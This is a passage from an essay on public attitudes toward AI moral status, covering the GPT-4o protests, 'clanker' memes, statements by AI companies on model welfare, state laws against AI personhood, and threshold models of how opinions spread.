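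*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days of protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it, for example at work. Several people used the language of bereavement, and one regretted not getting to say goodbye. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write for an audience may exaggerate.

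Grief is also not the same as moral concern. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gives a better idea of what protesters wanted, from 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 27,560 made at least one specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| That OpenAI explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 42% |
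| Stop changing how the model behaves | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 13% |
| Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |

The last category combines the interests of people and machines. It contains 6% of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, so at most 6% were about AI's own welfare. Most protesters who made demands asked for better treatment of customers. These figures are provisional. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model the protesters were defending, and had not yet checked its classification of demands against human judgment.

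Protesters may have influenced one another, but they had also all lost the same model on the same day. Wu found that posting rose sharply around changes to the model, as would be expected if users were reacting to the same event. Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private grievances into a collective protest about rights. Rights language appeared in about half of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed (16 of 31), compared with about 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. However, 31 posts is a small sample, and complaining that a company took away a choice is already close to claiming a right to it.

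The communication researcher Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users described the loss as a deletion, some as a departure and some as a death (*Deletion, Departure, Death*, 2024). Their descriptions depended partly on whether they saw the companion as a person, an idea, data or a service. The shutdown alone cannot explain these differences, because all the users experienced it. They may have taken their ideas about the companion from other users.

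### "Clanker"

While some people were mourning a chatbot, others were joking about "clankers", a word that soldiers in *Star Wars* use as an insult for battle droids. In 2025 it became a popular insult for real robots and AI systems. Michigan Public (2025) describes a video set in 2044, with over 7.7 million views, in which a father meets his daughter's robot boyfriend, coughs "clanker" into his fist and shouts at the robot to stay away from her. The man playing the father is Black, and many of these memes imitate the racism that Black Americans have faced.

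A joke like this could be at the expense of robots, of racists or of people who might one day take offence on a robot's behalf, so its popularity is a poor measure of contempt for machines. In Rolling Stone India, the linguist Adam Aleksic argues that such words spread because they provoke mixed reactions and algorithms reward strong feelings. He thinks they attract people who dislike AI, people who want to seem edgy and people who are afraid of being the "woke" friend. This last group may be laughing to fit in, whatever they think of robots.

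People also argue about whether "clanker" is a slur. Mütt (2026), in *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives*, studied these arguments in news articles and on Reddit. Many people said it couldn't be a slur in the usual sense. Others treated it as one, in some cases because the people who used it also used racial slurs. That objection is about harm to people, not about whether robots can be wronged. Related insults, such as "prompstitute" for certain users of AI, target people directly. These may discourage sympathy for machines more than "clanker" does, because they can embarrass the people they target, while "clanker" presumably can't embarrass a delivery robot.

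The word could reduce or increase moral concern for machines. People who hear friends use it might conclude that contempt for machines is normal. But people seldom invent slurs for household appliances, so the joke may also lead them to imagine robots as a group that others could mistreat. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

### What companies have said

Companies have taken opposing positions on whether AI might deserve moral concern. On 24 April 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced a research programme on "model welfare". It said there was no scientific consensus on whether AI systems could be conscious, and proposed to look for signs of distress and for precautions that take little effort. On 15 August it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations in rare cases of persistent abuse, though it stressed that their moral status was highly uncertain.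 That November, it promised to preserve the weights (the numbers a model needs to run) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. In January 2026 it again described Claude's moral status as uncertain, in a published document that it uses to train Claude.

On 19 August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published the best-known reply to this approach, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*. He argued that there was no evidence that current AI is conscious, but that developers could soon build systems that convincingly seem to be. He predicted that people would then campaign for AI rights and citizenship, some would lose touch with reality, and society would give less attention to humans and animals. He therefore wanted companies to avoid giving AI the outward signs of consciousness, and he called work on model welfare premature and dangerous.

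Neither company claims that today's AI can feel, but they disagree about which mistake is worse. If a chatbot might be suffering, an easy precaution seems sensible, but it may itself persuade users that there is someone to protect. Suleyman's proposal to remove the signs of consciousness from a machine carries the opposite risk, because it would make any feelings the machine had harder to notice without removing them.

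Readers also have reasons to discount both statements. Anthropic may benefit from seeming conscientious or from suggesting that its product is remarkable. Microsoft sells AI as a tool for work, and would have trouble selling it if customers had obligations to it. But both companies know more than most people about how their systems work.

A company can also influence users through what its chatbot says about itself. In June 2025 Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, wrote that the company wanted its models to treat AI consciousness as an open question, although in practice they often just answered no. A change to this answer could reach hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, few of whom would know that OpenAI had chosen it.

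Nobody seems to have published measurements of how these statements affected public opinion. Pauketat and colleagues showed that a description of an AI can change people's answers, but their experiments did not test statements by real companies. A survey comparing opinion in July and September 2025 would be hard to interpret, because any of several events in August could have caused a change. News outlets covered the "clanker" memes in the first week, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on the 7th, and Anthropic and Suleyman made their announcements on the 15th and 19th.

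### Laws against AI personhood

Several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies it to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government and courts from recognising AI as a person in 2024. Idaho's law came before ChatGPT, and all three laws mention nature or animals, so legislators were probably thinking at least as much about campaigns for the rights of rivers and wildlife as about chatbots.

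Ohio's House Bill 469, which Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, is more clearly about AI. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient", prevent them from marrying, owning property or running companies, and make people responsible for any harm their systems cause. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the legislative session in December 2026.

Legislators are entitled to deny AI systems legal personhood, but they can't settle by vote whether those systems can feel, which is a question of fact, like whether lobsters feel pain. Someone could support the rest of the Ohio bill and still think it is wrong to be cruel to a machine. Because a company may want to blame its chatbot for bad advice, there is good reason to keep humans responsible, whether or not the chatbot has feelings.

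Laws might still affect attitudes by showing people what others think. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2017) studied this in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*. After the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of same-sex marriage in 2015, people thought that other Americans supported it more, but their own attitudes did not change. If laws on AI work the same way, a ban on AI personhood could make people less willing to defend machines in public without making them care less in private. But opinions about AI may be easier to change because they may be less settled than opinions about same-sex marriage, which Americans had argued about for decades.

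Researchers could test the effect of such a law by comparing attitudes in Ohio and similar states before and after it passed. Existing national surveys are too small for this. Ohio has about 3.5% of the US population, so a survey of 1,099 people, like the 2024 AIMS survey, would include about 38 from the state. A result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 16 points either way. Researchers would need to survey perhaps a thousand people in each state separately, starting before the law passed.

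### When small differences become large ones

Even good surveys of private opinion may not predict what people will say or do publicly. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained one reason in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before they join in. The five children around a robot in the earlier example had thresholds from 0 to 4. Granovetter's main example was a crowd of 100 potential rioters.

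Suppose 100 people, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, are deciding whether to say publicly that people can wrong a chatbot. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which leads the person with a threshold of 1 to speak, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but the process stops there because everyone else now needs at least two examples. Only one person speaks instead of 100, although 99 of the 100 are unchanged and the other is only slightly more cautious.

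The process can restart if someone outside the group, such as a company executive, also speaks up. The group then has two examples, which is enough for the two people whose threshold is now 2. Four people have then spoken, and eventually everyone does. A statement could therefore have a large effect in one group and none in another, even if it persuades nobody that chatbots can feel.

Such a perfect sequence of thresholds is unlikely, and in a large population someone else would usually replace the missing person. But Granovetter found that sudden jumps can also occur when thresholds follow a bell curve. If the average threshold among 100 people is 25 and the standard deviation is 12, about four people end up acting. If the standard deviation is 13, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread includes a few more people who need little encouragement. The average is the same in both cases,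 so a survey that reported only the average would not show the difference.

### Forecasts of a divided society

Some researchers expect disagreement about AI consciousness to become a serious social conflict. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, warned in 2024 of "social ruptures" between people who think AI systems can suffer and people who think they can't. Lucius Caviola, a social scientist at Cambridge, also worries about a future in which AI seems conscious to the public while experts strongly disagree about whether it is, as he explains in an interview for the PRISM podcast episode *A Future with Digital Minds?*

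Caviola and the philosopher Bradford Saad surveyed 67 experts about "digital minds", which they defined as computer systems with subjective experience and at least as much capacity for welfare as a typical human. The median expert gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle, and a 50% probability that the first would exist by 2050. Most also expected the number to grow quickly. The median forecast was that within ten years of the first digital mind, their combined capacity for welfare would match that of all eight billion humans.

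Caviola acknowledges that people may study digital minds because they already think them likely, or that studying the subject might have persuaded them. Forums raise the same problem of telling selection from influence. He finds some reassurance in the work of Dreksler and colleagues, who surveyed AI researchers recruited through their publications and got similar forecasts. But those researchers were forecasting AI with any subjective experience at all. The digital-minds experts gave similar probabilities for something much more demanding, so they were probably more confident than the AI researchers, and selection could be the reason.

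The public's starting point is also uncertain. Caviola says that only about 23% of people who have never thought about AI consciousness consider it possible. But in the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical member of the public gave only a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. The questions or the samples must have differed a good deal. Someone who assumes the public starts out sceptical will forecast a much larger change than someone who assumes it starts out mostly open to the idea.

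Calum Chace, one of the interview's hosts, also compares AI with animals. He points out that most people eat meat despite long debates about how animals should be treated, and he expects society to decide about AI in a similar way, through what people do. Caviola agrees, and he, Birch and the philosopher Jeff Sebo develop the comparison in *What Will Society Think About AI Consciousness?* (2025), which covers psychological, social and economic influences on how people see animals' minds. If the comparison holds, many people could come to believe that AI can suffer and still use it much as they do now.

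Unlike pigs, chatbots can argue for better treatment, but their makers can also train them to deny that they feel anything. Farmers benefit financially when customers don't think much about pigs' feelings. Companies that sell AI companions may profit if customers think their chatbot cares about them, but not if those customers demand limits on how much it works. Most people accept that pigs feel pain, but they disagree about whether AI can.

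Visibility is another difference, and it could be crucial in a threshold model. Vegetarians reveal their choice whenever they eat with other people, so their friends can count them, but hardly anyone sees how a person treats a chatbot at home. Private kindness to machines could become common without encouraging anyone else, unless people talk or post about it or sign petitions.

Whether society divides may also depend on who listens to whom. If the 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99 all listen to one another, they all end up saying that people can wrong a chatbot. But if they split into two forums, with thresholds from 0 to 49 in one and from 50 to 99 in the other, and pay attention only to their own forum, everyone in the first will say so and nobody in the second will, because no one there is willing to start. The population is then completely divided, even though the most cautious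 person in the first forum and the least cautious in the second have thresholds of 49 and 50.

This example shows how a division could occur, but not that one is likely. Real people belong to several groups, see hostile posts from others and change their minds about what they are willing to say. Nobody has measured people's thresholds for defending a machine. Researchers could estimate them by telling randomly chosen participants that 5%, 20% or 50% of their friends had signed a petition on AI welfare, and then inviting them to sign it under their own names. Asking participants privately whether AI can suffer would show whether those who refused to sign disagreed with the petition or were waiting for more of their friends to sign.
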